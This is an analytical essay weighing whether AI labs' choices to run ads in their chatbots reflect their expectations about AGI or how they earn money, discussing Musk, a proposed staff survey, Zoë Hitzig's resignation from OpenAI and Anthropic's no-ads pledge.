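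This is the plainest version of the defence of OpenAI's ads, and it comes from Musk, who says AGI is almost here. But his forecasts aren't a reliable guide to what he believes. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within about two years, and he has a long record of optimistic dates for other technologies. X also relied on advertising before it merged with xAI, so putting ads in Grok extends a business Musk already had.

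### What staff believe

A survey can measure beliefs more directly than a product can. Ideally, Anthropic and OpenAI would anonymously survey their staff about when they expect AGI and publish the answers. An anonymous engineer has less reason to impress investors than Amodei or Altman does.

The answers could still be biased, because staff often own shares in their company and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to a lab. But both biases would affect the two companies in much the same way, so comparing their results would be fairer than relying on either alone.

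The question would need careful wording. An AI system could discover a new drug and still be unable to do most office jobs, so staff could expect great scientific discoveries within three years without expecting AGI.

The critics would have strong support if OpenAI's staff expected AGI much later than Anthropic's did. If the two groups gave similar answers, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI sells ads and Anthropic doesn't because OpenAI has less expectation of AGI soon. Similar answers seem more likely, because the two companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

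Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing ads, and explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times. She worried that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, though she didn't think ads were immoral in themselves. She compared the company to Facebook, which had made promises about privacy and later weakened them.

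Hitzig's reasons, like those in Anthropic's pledge, concern trust and incentives. She didn't argue that OpenAI's leaders had stopped expecting AGI. If many people inside the company had read the ads that way, some of the researchers who joined to build AGI would probably have left and given that as their reason, but her departure isn't an example of this. Still, a single resignation is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believe, because most people who leave a company don't explain why in a newspaper, and those who stay may keep any doubts private.

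### Timelines or existing income?

How a company earns its money explains these choices better than its stated timeline does. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, large losses and no other profitable business to cover them, and it introduced ads quickly. Google had a similar audience but could afford to wait. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has relatively few free users, and it has pledged not to run ads. Meta and X were already selling ads and have looked for ways to use AI to sell more.

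Microsoft and Amazon, which are not in the table, follow the same pattern. Both already had salespeople and advertisers when they began putting ads in their AI assistants. Microsoft, which sold ads on its search engine, has put sponsored listings below the answers of its Copilot chatbot since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*. Amazon, which sells ads to the merchants on its site, has been testing ads in its shopping assistant.

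This explanation is too easy to adjust after the fact. Google didn't put ads in Gemini in 2025, which one can explain by saying that a rich company has no need to hurry, but if it had, one could have said that an advertising company naturally sells ads. A stricter version is that a company puts ads in its assistant when it has many free users and no better way to earn money from them. That version fits OpenAI and Anthropic but fits Google less well, because Google is preparing to add ads that it doesn't need.

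Five companies are too few to establish much. If Meta's use of chats and the plans at Google and xAI count as selling ads, Anthropic is the only one of the five that doesn't sell them. Any trait that only Anthropic has, such as earning mainly from businesses, will then seem to predict perfectly which labs avoid ads, even if it is irrelevant. A trait assigned at random to one of the five companies would fall on Anthropic a fifth of the time. Even if two companies avoided ads, a trait assigned at random to two of the five would match them one time in ten.

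The other companies' decisions are partly responses to OpenAI's. Google waited to see how people reacted to the ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic built a marketing campaign around them. The five companies in the table therefore provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

We may eventually learn more from changes within a company. Suppose Claude gained as many free users as ChatGPT has now, so that ads could earn Anthropic billions of dollars a year. If Anthropic then started selling ads, that would favour the explanation based on income. If it still refused, income could no longer explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's principles or its expectations about AGI would become much more likely explanations.
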